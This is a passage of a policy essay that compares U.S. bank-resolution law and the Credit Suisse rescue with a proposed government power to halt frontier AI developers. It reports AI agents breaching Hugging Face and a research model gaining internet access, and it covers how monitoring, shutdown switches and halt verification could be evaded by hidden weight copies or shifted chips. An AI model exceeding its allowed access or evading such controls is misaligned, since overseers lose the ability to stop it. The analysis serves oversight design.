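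That is partly unfair to Title II, since shareholders are paid last and the managers responsible lose their jobs. But the worry about creditors is reasonable, because the FDIC can favor some of them with money borrowed from the Treasury. A short-term lender who expected such treatment would have little reason to care how risky the company was.

The committee's Democrats replied that without Title II the government would face the same choice as in 2008, between a bailout and a disorderly bankruptcy. They pointed out that on the day of the committee's vote, regulators had rejected the bankruptcy plans of five of the largest banks. They also doubted that a bankruptcy court could manage without government-backed loans, which Republicans were unwilling to provide. The National Bankruptcy Conference, a group of specialists in the procedure Republicans preferred, wanted to keep Title II even if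 Congress improved the bankruptcy code.

The Democrats seem to have had the better argument about repeal, because the bill provided no fallback if bankruptcy failed. The Republicans' complaints about discretion were better reasons to amend the power than to abolish it.

### A saving that came from the calendar

The budget office estimated that repeal would reduce federal deficits by $15.2 billion over ten years.

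| Effect of repeal, 2017–2026 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Less spending by the Orderly Liquidation Fund | 21.3 |
| More spending on failed insured banks | −1.0 |
| Less revenue from charges on financial companies | −5.1 |
| Reduction in deficits | 15.2 |

Most of this saving came from timing. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the FDIC will borrow $500 billion in the tenth year and recover all of it over the following five. A ten-year estimate would show an expected cost of $5 billion, because the repayments arrive after the period ends. The budget office said charges on the industry would eventually cover the fund's spending.

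The second row of the table is a small point in Title II's favor. The budget office expected creditors to lose more in a bankruptcy than in a Title II takeover. Some of those creditors would be insured banks, and the larger losses might cause a few of them to fail.

A standby power to halt AI developers could have the same accounting problem if it came with loans or compensation. Its average cost would appear in every budget estimate, and legislators could count its repeal as savings. A halt order without funding would avoid this, but the developer would have to find its own cash.

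### The Treasury keeps the power

In June 2017 the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, a broad rollback of Dodd-Frank that included repeal of Title II, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Republicans held 52 seats. The Senate never voted on the bill, and the banking law Congress passed in 2018 left Title II in place.

The Trump administration had looked likely to support repeal. *OLA in the Trump Administration*, an analysis by the consultancy FedFin, reported that President Trump had rejected the use of Title II and that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had cast considerable doubt on whether his department would ever authorize it. But the review Trump ordered, the U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018), recommended keeping the power for extraordinary circumstances. It agreed with critics that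 Title II gave officials "far too much unchecked administrative discretion" and proposed narrowing the power and making it less necessary.

Congress would make Orderly Liquidation Authority less necessary by adding a Chapter 14 for financial companies to the bankruptcy code. A failing parent company would file for bankruptcy and ask a judge to approve the transfer of most of its assets, including its subsidiaries, to a bridge company within 48 hours.

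From there, Chapter 14 would work much like the FDIC's own plan for a large banking group, except that a judge would supervise it and private lenders would have to provide the money. If the subsidiaries needed $60 billion to get through the first week, the company would have to borrow it during the panic that had caused its failure. The Treasury acknowledged that private financing might be insufficient, which was its main reason for keeping Title II in reserve.

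To narrow Title II itself, the Treasury proposed several changes:

- A judge would review all seven of the secretary's findings, instead of two.
- A bankruptcy court would rule on creditors' claims.
- Only suppliers essential to vital services could receive favored treatment.
- Any loans from the fund would require collateral and last no longer than necessary.
- The bridge company would pay taxes.

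American Banker's *Treasury endorses FDIC failure cleanup powers with caveats* describes Treasury's report as an appeal to both sides. The report was also a sensible compromise, but Congress has not created Chapter 14 or adopted the proposed review of all seven findings.

Mnuchin may also have found it easier than the House did to leave the power in place. Title II can't be used without the Treasury secretary's approval, so a secretary who disliked it could decline to use it. Repeal would have taken that choice away from every later secretary too, including one facing a failure like Lehman's.

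### Less interest in repeal, lighter planning

There is little sign of a serious attempt at repeal in 2025 or 2026. The House committee held a hearing called *Dodd-Frank Turns 15* in July 2025, but Congress has since paid more attention to the least-cost rule for failed banks. The committee approved the *Least Cost Exception Act* (2025) a week after its introduction, but that bill would not change Title II.

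The FDIC has meanwhile been cutting back on preparation. Its chairman, Travis Hill, wants resolution plans to give officials quick access to operating data instead of long narratives (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). Later in June 2026, the agency formally proposed lighter planning requirements for big banks and lower insurance fees (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). Some welcomed the change, while others remained concerned (Bautzer 2026, *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*).

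Hill has a point, because in 2023 FDIC staff had enough written description but too little usable data. Regulators still review the plans, and in September 2026 they published comments on plans from 15 banking organizations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026). Still, lighter plans will help in a crisis only if the FDIC regularly checks that banks can produce the data.

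### What protected Title II, and what would protect an AI halt power

Several things seem to have kept Title II alive. Applying them to AI is a matter of inference.

| Protection | Would a power to halt an AI developer have it? |
|---|---|
| Repeal normally needs 60 votes in the Senate | Yes, but so would creating the power |
| Officials want an alternative to a bailout or a chaotic bankruptcy | Partly; some may prefer improvised measures with fewer conditions |
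| Foreign regulators expect the United States to have it | Not yet |
| It costs companies little until someone uses it | Yes for the order itself, but not for tests, shutdown controls or a compensation pool |

Foreign expectations gave even banks a reason to accept Title II. The U.S. Treasury warned that without it, foreign regulators would probably impose new requirements on American banks' operations abroad. AI developers have no such reason to want a halt power at home, but they might if other countries gave easier market access to developers whose home governments could reliably stop them.

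Title II has probably also escaped repeal because large financial companies would pay for it only after a takeover that ended in a shortfall. Living wills cost them money every time they file one, and the FDIC has chosen to lighten those planning rules. Similarly, an AI statute's emergency power might survive while developers lobbied successfully against the tests that made it usable.

The government has also never turned anyone against Title II by using it. An AI halt power might not go unused for long, given how quickly the government acted in June 2026. A badly justified first order could turn the whole industry against the law.

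### Keeping a dormant power usable

A law can stay in force while the ability to carry it out declines or never fully develops. In 2023, more than twelve years after Title II was enacted, an FDIC OIG review found good progress on plans for the giant banks but serious gaps elsewhere. The FDIC lacked complete operating procedures and had not worked out how to adapt its plans to other kinds of company, such as insurers. It had not written two regulations that Dodd-Frank required. It needed more staff and better exercises, and it had no plan for several large companies failing at once.

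These gaps matter most in the situation Title II was meant to address. The surprises in 2008 came from an investment bank and an insurer, the kinds of companies the FDIC was least prepared for. The inspector general attributed the gaps to other important work that kept taking priority.

The FDIC accepted all 17 recommendations and planned to carry them out by the end of 2025. The evaluation's undated web page, FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority*, lists the recommendation on policies and procedures as unimplemented. The FDIC did publish an account in 2024 of how it would handle the failure of a giant bank. According to FedFin's *FDIC Plan to Resolve GSIBs Fails to Answer Many Key Questions*, this was its first public statement since 2013 on carrying out that strategy.

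The U.S. Code's *Inspector General reviews* (2020) requires the FDIC's inspector general to audit any Title II liquidation, but only after one begins. An AI statute could require an independent review every two years from the day it took effect. The review should give figures, such as how many trained staff the department has, how long its last drill took and which required rules are overdue. If every report listed overdue rules at the top, it would be difficult to overlook two missing regulations for twelve years.

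Officials need drills as much as developers do. Testers could hand the Commerce Department a file of evidence about an imaginary model on a Friday evening, without warning. The department would have until noon on Saturday to decide whether the evidence justified an order, draft one with written reasons, and work out how to verify compliance. A retired judge could then look for weaknesses. Some files should describe models that don't meet the legal test, so that officials also practice refusing. The people who would sign a real order should take part, because a drill for junior staff alone would leave out the hardest decision.

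A sunset clause forces legislators to look at a law again before it expires, which is attractive for a technology that changes as fast as AI. But renewal can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the power is needed. If Title II had been due to expire after seven years, it would probably have lapsed, because Congress would have had to renew it in July 2017, a month after the House voted to repeal it.

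Congress could instead schedule a vote every few years and let the power continue unless both chambers voted to end it. The details need more frequent attention, so the Commerce Department could review the computing threshold every year, with the old figure in force until it chose a new one. Congress would have to let the department lower the threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't do.

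The department would also have to give its specialists related work between emergencies, or their attention would drift to other things, as the FDIC's did. They could inspect developers' shutdown controls in ordinary years, so that they would already know the companies' systems and engineers when an order came.

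## Can countries agree on emergency powers in advance?

Foreign regulators expect the United States to keep a power like Title II because their governments agreed on a common list of such powers in 2011. The list is not legally binding, but most of the countries that agreed to it have broadly aligned their laws with it. The collapse of Credit Suisse, a global bank, in March 2023 tested how useful the agreement was in an emergency.

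### A standard without legal force

At their 2009 Pittsburgh summit, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for ways to let a giant financial firm fail with less damage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) adopted a standard in response in October 2011. The latest version, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), keeps the original twelve attributes. Revisions in 2014 and 2024 only added guidance, for instance on insurers and clearing houses.

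Under the standard, a national authority should be able to do all of the following without the consent of a failing firm's owners or creditors:

- take control of the firm and run it
- replace its managers and recover money from those responsible
- keep its essential services going
- move its assets and debts to a buyer or a temporary bridge bank
- briefly stop its trading partners from canceling contracts
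- write down its debts or turn them into shares

Title II, which Congress had passed fifteen months earlier, gives the FDIC some version of each power. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, so no country has to enact these powers. The FSB relies on publicity instead. Members report which powers they have, regulators from other countries review how well they have followed the standard, and the FSB publishes the results.

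The standard also calls for a crisis management group for each of the world's most important banks. The FSB notes that these groups have existed for over ten years. In each group, the bank's home regulators meet regulators from the main countries where it does business. They plan together for the bank's failure and sign an agreement on who will do what and which information they will share.

One of their hardest jobs is recognition, because one government's order does not automatically bind another country's courts. Suppose the Swiss regulator, FINMA, cancels a bond whose contract follows English law. The bondholder could sue in London for full repayment, and would lose only if English law gave effect to the Swiss order.

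### Who has adopted it

The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) covers 25 jurisdictions as of September 2025. Most have the basic laws for resolving failing banks, but gaps remain. Brazil and Türkiye were still drafting several reforms. Some of India's powers do not cover state-owned banks, and China and Singapore can generally write down only a bank's lower-ranking debt. Governments supplied most of the information themselves, and the FSB warns that having a power does not mean it will work. Russia's entry dates from 2021 because its authorities have agreed not to attend FSB meetings for now.

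The crisis management groups also assessed 29 global banks in their tenth round of checks. They were broadly satisfied, but still saw problems with imposing losses on bondholders across borders and with funding a bank after a takeover. Some authorities have run crisis simulations together. The FSB thinks the remaining weaknesses lie in carrying out the rules, so it planned a peer review of public funding for failed banks rather than major new standards for 2026. It has also set up a task force on cross-border use of bail-in, the central tool of the 14-year-old standard.

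### The plan for Credit Suisse

In October 2022, after rumors about its solvency spread on social media, Credit Suisse lost up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. It survived because it had 230 billion francs in cash and assets it could easily sell. FINMA had already begun intensive meetings with the bank's crisis management group that summer. According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), FINMA valued the bank twice, drafted the legal orders and gave foreign regulators English translations so they could prepare to recognize the orders.

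The planned bail-in through the parent company would have given the bank top-quality capital worth about 44 percent of its risk-adjusted assets, roughly three times what large global banks normally hold.

A second run on Credit Suisse began on March 15, 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Members of its crisis management group received near-final resolution documents on the morning of Saturday, March 18. On Sunday the Swiss authorities chose a merger with UBS instead of resolution.

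| | Prepared plan | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (AT1) | Lose everything | Lose everything, about 16 billion francs at face value |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Have more than 50 billion francs of debt turned into shares | Lose nothing |
| Central bank loans with a government guarantee | Up to 100 billion francs | Up to 100 billion francs |
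| Government cover for losses on assets | None | Up to 9 billion francs, after UBS has borne the first 5 billion |
| Shareholder votes | Not needed | Suspended at both banks by emergency ordinance |

The merger reversed the usual order in which shareholders and bondholders take losses. The AT1 bonds had a total market value of about 5 billion francs on the Friday before, so investors already expected heavy losses.

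Switzerland would have needed emergency law either way because, according to the Federal Department of Finance, no statute allowed government-backed loans of this kind, although they are a standard tool internationally. The government was able to create them in a weekend because officials had already drafted an amendment to the banking act. A country that can't pass a halt law for AI could at least draft one in advance.

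### Was the agreement a failure?

The Swiss authorities feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders, a week after the American bank failures, would spread the panic. It is hard to check afterwards whether they were right. But the FSB's reviewers interviewed 13 large investors, who saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank, and most of them had expected the bail-in. Foreign regulators also said they had been ready to support the bail-in.

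The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given the Swiss an "executable alternative." But the FSB was judging its own standard, and a plan that officials prepare for months and then reject is at best a partial success. Still, the cooperation between regulators seems to have worked. Officials rejected the plan because of doubts about how markets would react.

One legal problem came from US securities law, which treats exchanging bail-in bonds for shares as a sale of securities. American investors held a large portion of the bonds. A company must register such a sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption, and the SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance. Its staff doubted that a bank could prepare the required disclosures over a weekend. FINMA had found an approach that it expected would comply, and the FSB saw no serious obstacle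 left, so the bail-in could probably have gone ahead with some legal risk. But the SEC received its invitation to the crisis management group only in November 2022, after the first run, and then took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the terms.

Countries outside the group had problems too. The write-down of the AT1 bonds alarmed investors elsewhere, and authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union had to reassure them about similar bonds. The FSB now wants home regulators to contact more countries beforehand, especially those where markets open first.

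### The Swiss courts

The write-down has fared worst in court. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) states that the order had no legal basis. The bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a defined event, and the judges held that this event had not happened, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the government had provided cash rather than capital. The court also held that a clause the government had added to its emergency ordinance that same Sunday was unconstitutional.

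About 3,000 complainants had appealed. The court has not decided whether to reverse the write-off, and FINMA (2025) said it would take the case to the Federal Supreme Court. Chervet and Schank (2026) report in *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat* that law journals have criticized the ruling as far too formalistic.

The Federal Supreme Court has ruled more favorably for the government. It rejected a damages claim from a man who had invested 149,900 francs in Credit Suisse and received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 old ones, according to the court's *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025). In written reasons published in September 2026, the judges accepted that the conditions for emergency law had existed, although in Bilanz's view they left some questions open (*Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht*, 2026). In October the court also upheld the cancellation of bonuses for the bank's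 top three levels of management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). A lower court had thought the government could only suspend them. The AT1 case was still pending that month, more than three and a half years after the merger, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

Bondholders also sued Switzerland in the United States and lost. According to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026), an appeals court held that the country had acted as a regulator, not a private market participant. The ruling is a useful precedent for AI halts because a developer's foreign investors might bring similar suits.

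In June 2025 the Swiss government called for more capital at large banks with foreign subsidiaries, a wider choice of tools when a bank fails, and powers for FINMA to intervene earlier and impose fines. It planned to present most of the draft laws in summer 2026.

### A common list for AI

Governments have no equivalent list for halting an AI developer. The one below is an inference from the banking standard.

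| Item | What each country would do | Closest banking equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt | Let named officials stop a model's training, internal use and release | Taking control of a failing bank |
| Custody of weights | Lock down any copies on its territory and forbid their use | Control over a failed bank's assets |
| Notice | Warn governments that host copies of the model or have many users | Crisis management groups |
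| Recognition | Temporarily enforce another country's order against computers on its own soil | Recognition of foreign takeovers |
| Joint drills | Practice a halt with other governments every year | Cross-border crisis simulations |

Suppose an American developer keeps copies of a model in Virginia, Norway and Singapore. The US government issues a halt order at 6 p.m. on a Friday in January, which is midnight in Norway and 7 a.m. on Saturday in Singapore. If the managers obey, they can switch off all three copies themselves. If they refuse, or have lost control of the model, people in Norway and Singapore have to stop the machines there. A recognition rule could require data centers in both countries to obey the American order for 72 hours while their own governments review the evidence.

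The rule should grant automatic recognition only to a country's orders against developers based in its own territory. Otherwise, a country could use the rule to shut down a foreign competitor worldwide.

Custody is also delicate, because Norwegian officials who took possession of the weights would hold an extremely valuable American secret. It would be safer for them to seal the machines, with each government holding part of the key. Notices would also have to leave out the details of a dangerous jailbreak. The model's name, the terms of the order and the location of the copies would be enough for the first few hours.

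Each leading developer could have its own crisis management group. Among other things, the group would look for conflicts like the one over securities law. Export controls are a likely source, since the American directive of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar rule might stop an engineer in Norway from helping to secure the model.

### Would rivals sign it?

Countries had selfish reasons to accept the banking standard. Big banks need access to foreign markets, and regulators can make that access depend on whether a bank's home country has good rules. A foreign bank's disorderly failure also hurts the banks that trade with it, so no country gains much by refusing to adopt the standard.

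American and Chinese AI developers depend less on selling in each other's countries, and a halt in one country could help the other's developers catch up. This would make it fairly easy to get a halt recognized abroad, because a rival government would probably be glad to switch off an American model in its own country. It would be much less willing to admit that a domestic model was dangerous, or to stop that model because an American one had the same flaw.

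Suppose the United States halts a flawed model for 45 days, and a Chinese model probably shares the flaw. China would gain $5 billion of business by leaving its model running. If its officials believe the flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs China $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion, so they keep it running. If they believed the chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and stopping would be in China's own interest.

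Shared evidence may therefore matter more than shared powers. But Chinese and American officials would each have reason to doubt alarming test results from the other, since each country would benefit if its rival stopped. Tests that both sides could run for themselves would be more convincing than a report.

The FSB's membership gives some grounds for hope, since China and the United States both belong to it and report on their emergency powers over banks. But Russia's absence shows how quickly such cooperation can end when relations break down.

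An agreement among allies looks more realistic as a first step. American developers want customers in Europe and Japan, so governments there could require any developer selling there to be based in a country whose government has the power to halt it. Chinese developers who wanted those customers would face the same condition.

### China's plans and the Manchester Compact

China has started preparing at home. In February 2025 it included AI security in its national emergency response plan, and that April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. This makes it more likely that a foreign government would find someone in Beijing responsible for handling AI emergencies. But a national plan does not commit China to warning other countries or enforcing their orders.

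The most prominent international proposal is the "Manchester Compact," which Britain announced it would seek through its G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure corresponds to the notice in the list above, and independent checks could resemble the FSB's peer reviews. None of the four parts is a power to halt a developer, although countries could write one into the part on human oversight.

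The G20 is a sensible place to start because its leaders asked for the banking standard and endorsed it two years later. At that pace, a request in late 2027 would lead to an AI standard in late 2029. If adoption were as slow as it has been for banks, some countries would still have gaps in 2043.

Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). The United States acted first on banks, so other countries had a working text to study. Britain might persuade more governments if it had its own halt power to show them. In the meantime, a few countries could exchange emergency contacts and run a joint drill with little or no new law.

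## What would a government need before it could use such a power on an AI developer?

A halt law would not help officials much if they could not tell which model was dangerous or check that it had stopped. The FDIC can act over a weekend because it has information, staff, practice and money before anything goes wrong. At the end of 2026, most of the equivalent resources for AI belong to the developers or to outside evaluators they have invited in.

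### What stands behind the FDIC

Insured banks file a standard financial report every quarter, and government examiners inspect each bank at least once every 12 to 18 months. The largest banks have examiners working with them all year. A bank can't keep examiners away from its books or edit their findings.

The FDIC had roughly 6,000 employees before it began cutting staff in 2025. Its insurance fund held about $137 billion at the end of 2024, and the agency can borrow up to $100 billion more from the Treasury. The failure of United Fidelity in November 2026 will probably use just over 1 percent of the fund's 2024 balance.

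Examiners still make mistakes, as they did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, but the Treasury could get a second opinion based on the same books.

| | Banks | Frontier AI developers, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People inside the company | Government examiners with a legal right to be there | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, by invitation |
| Regular data | Quarterly reports in one format | Safety reports that each company largely designs itself |
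| Government specialists | Thousands, at several agencies | A testing center inside the Commerce Department |
| Past cases | More than 3,500 failures | One forced withdrawal, in June 2026 |
| Money | An insurance fund and a Treasury credit line | No fund dedicated to halts |

### The government's own testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal office for testing frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which employs fewer people in total than the FDIC. Developers give CAISI access to models voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to hand over their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI agreed, according to Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*.

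OpenAI has proposed making these tests compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that under the company's plan CAISI still couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to meet its deadlines.

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each test takes six people 30 days. If the releases were evenly spaced, about ten testers could handle all twenty. If three developers released models in the same month, CAISI would need eighteen. These figures don't include staff to monitor models that developers use only internally.

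The government has resources that no developer has, including classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers. But Khan notes that it lacks the developers' talent and testing methods, and that agencies don't yet have workable arrangements for clearances and data sharing. She also suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for a halt power, since officials would have only a few companies to get to know.

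### Evaluators who work as guests

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions, a role it likened to that of resident bank examiners. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). As Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes, Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

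In its first assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

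METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

Bank examiners' reports are also secret, but a bank's regulator receives the whole report and can act on it. METR saw the evidence but can't order Anthropic to do anything, and the officials who might issue an order have no general right to see that evidence.

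OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Officials considering a halt would need the findings that day, even if a delay might be harmless for a research paper.

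In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it evaluates, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

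He is right about authority, but his conclusion is too harsh. METR told the public how much evidence was missing, and it disagreed with Anthropic in print about whether the company's models had reached a warning threshold. It also has some independence because of its funding, announcing in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is weaker in that respect, because Anthropic pays for it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

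Evaluators can also become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a government that gathered several developers' secrets in one office would attract more determined attackers.

### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence that a developer can stop its own work comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, its AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Its staff reviewed the paused work job by job to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company meant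 to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

OpenAI then paused more broadly, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

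OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its job. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

These measures are good evidence that stopping is technically possible, even at a company running a huge number of jobs. But the 35 seconds begin only after someone at OpenAI decides to act. Under the rules the company described in August, its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. The whole process could take an hour, with the switch itself taking about 1 percent of that time.

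Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A law that required a switch but did not address monitoring would cover only the cheaper of the two.

A halt imposed from outside would be a different test. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to stop and when to resume, and its engineers wanted the pause to work. Nobody had to find a hidden copy of a model or verify a hostile manager's claims. Control Room covers research, so it also doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model from millions of customers.

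Other developers didn't have to agree with OpenAI's judgment. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### When has a model failed?

Bank regulators can rely on a capital ratio calculated under established accounting rules, and a bank's cash balance is even harder to dispute. By the evening of March 9, 2023, even a non-expert could tell that Silicon Valley Bank was in trouble.

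AI has no equivalent rules. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and notes that even tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons lack agreed methods. Definitions can take years to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of which incidents counted was still not settled.

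METR's work at Anthropic shows how widely such estimates can vary. Using a combined score from many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

If a law had allowed a halt once progress doubled in speed, the main estimate would have fallen just short. But an official who wanted a halt could have cited a speedup of 2.8 times, and the developer could have cited 1.1. A judge with a day to decide would have had little basis for choosing between them.

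People who agree about how dangerous an AI model is can still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

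OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. A safety case would give officials something specific to examine. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can bring new kinds of behavior.

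An incident is easier to prove than a forecast. If an agent enters a government website without permission, the intrusion should appear in both the site's records and the developer's logs. A developer's failures, such as losing track of a copy of the weights or missing the time limit in a shutdown drill, can be just as clear. But an incident may come too late, so officials would still need tests for the worst dangers, where waiting for proof would be reckless.

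### Assets that can be copied

A bank's main assets are legal claims. Someone who copies the file on a $300,000 mortgage can't collect the payments, because the borrower owes them to the bank or whoever lawfully takes it over. Appointing the FDIC as receiver therefore gives it control of most of the bank's value.

A copied AI model works as well as the original. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would be a two-terabyte file, small enough for a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. OpenAI's staff may have longer than that to decide whether a serious alert is false.

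The work can also move to other models without theft. On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and required it to run in more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Chip use by other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

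Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips. For every 1,000 chips originally in use, the number running Astra would have fallen from about 255 to 104, while the number running other models rose from 745 to 873. The total in use would have dropped by only 23.

OpenAI did nothing wrong by reusing the chips, but an inspector who tried to verify a halt by measuring a data center's electricity use would have seen almost no change. To tell whether a banned project had stopped or continued under another name, the inspector would need records of which model each chip was running.

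The engineers and their methods can move too. A failed bank's managers can't reopen it elsewhere without a new charter and deposit insurance. But a halted developer's researchers could join another company and rebuild much of the model from memory, unless the law also covered that company. Rebuilding would take time and a lot of chips, so a halt could still delay the work by months.

### Ready on the first day

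No source sets out the minimum capacity a government would need for an AI halt, so the list here is inferred. It covers what a government would need to order a model stopped. Seizing a whole developer would also require replacement managers and far more money, which Congress could arrange later.

Most importantly, the government would need a trained staff. It could station six people at each of five developers, keep another twenty engineers to join whichever team had an emergency, and employ ten lawyers and investigators to prepare orders and evidence. At $400,000 each, including overheads, these sixty people would cost $24 million a year. METR's recent funding would cover almost three years of that, so finding the people would probably be harder than finding the money. The staff stationed at developers should rotate between companies, because anyone who spends years with the same colleagues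 may find it hard to report them.

These officials need a legal right to see unredacted evidence, including reports by outside evaluators. Otherwise a developer could redact the findings that would justify an order. In return, the law should punish leaks severely and require the most valuable secrets to stay on isolated computers.

Officials also need an up-to-date list of every copy of each leading model's weights, and access to records of which jobs run on which chips, at rented data centers as well as the developer's own. They can't draw up the list after an order arrives, because by then a manager who wants to evade the order has a reason to leave copies out.

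Before the power takes effect, the government should publish at least one test for each danger it expects to cite and state what result would count as failure. For dangers that nobody can yet test well, it should say which incidents would count as failure instead. Developers could then check their models in advance, and a judge could hold officials to their own standard, as happened in the MetLife case.

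The shutdown procedure has to work when the order comes from outside the company. Each developer should have someone on duty at all hours who can carry out a shutdown order. Officials should already have tested the procedure at least once on a harmless job, and confirmed from the logs that the job ended instead of accepting the company's word. If the person on duty refused an order, officials would need another method, such as a standing arrangement with the data center to cut the model's network connection.

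Finally, the government needs a modest cash reserve that it can spend that night. Renting 1,000 chips for a month of tests, at $3 an hour each, would cost about $2.2 million, and guarding sealed computers or hiring outside experts would add more. A reserve of $50 million should cover several such cases. Without one, officials might have to search old laws for an account they could use, as the Treasury did in September 2008.
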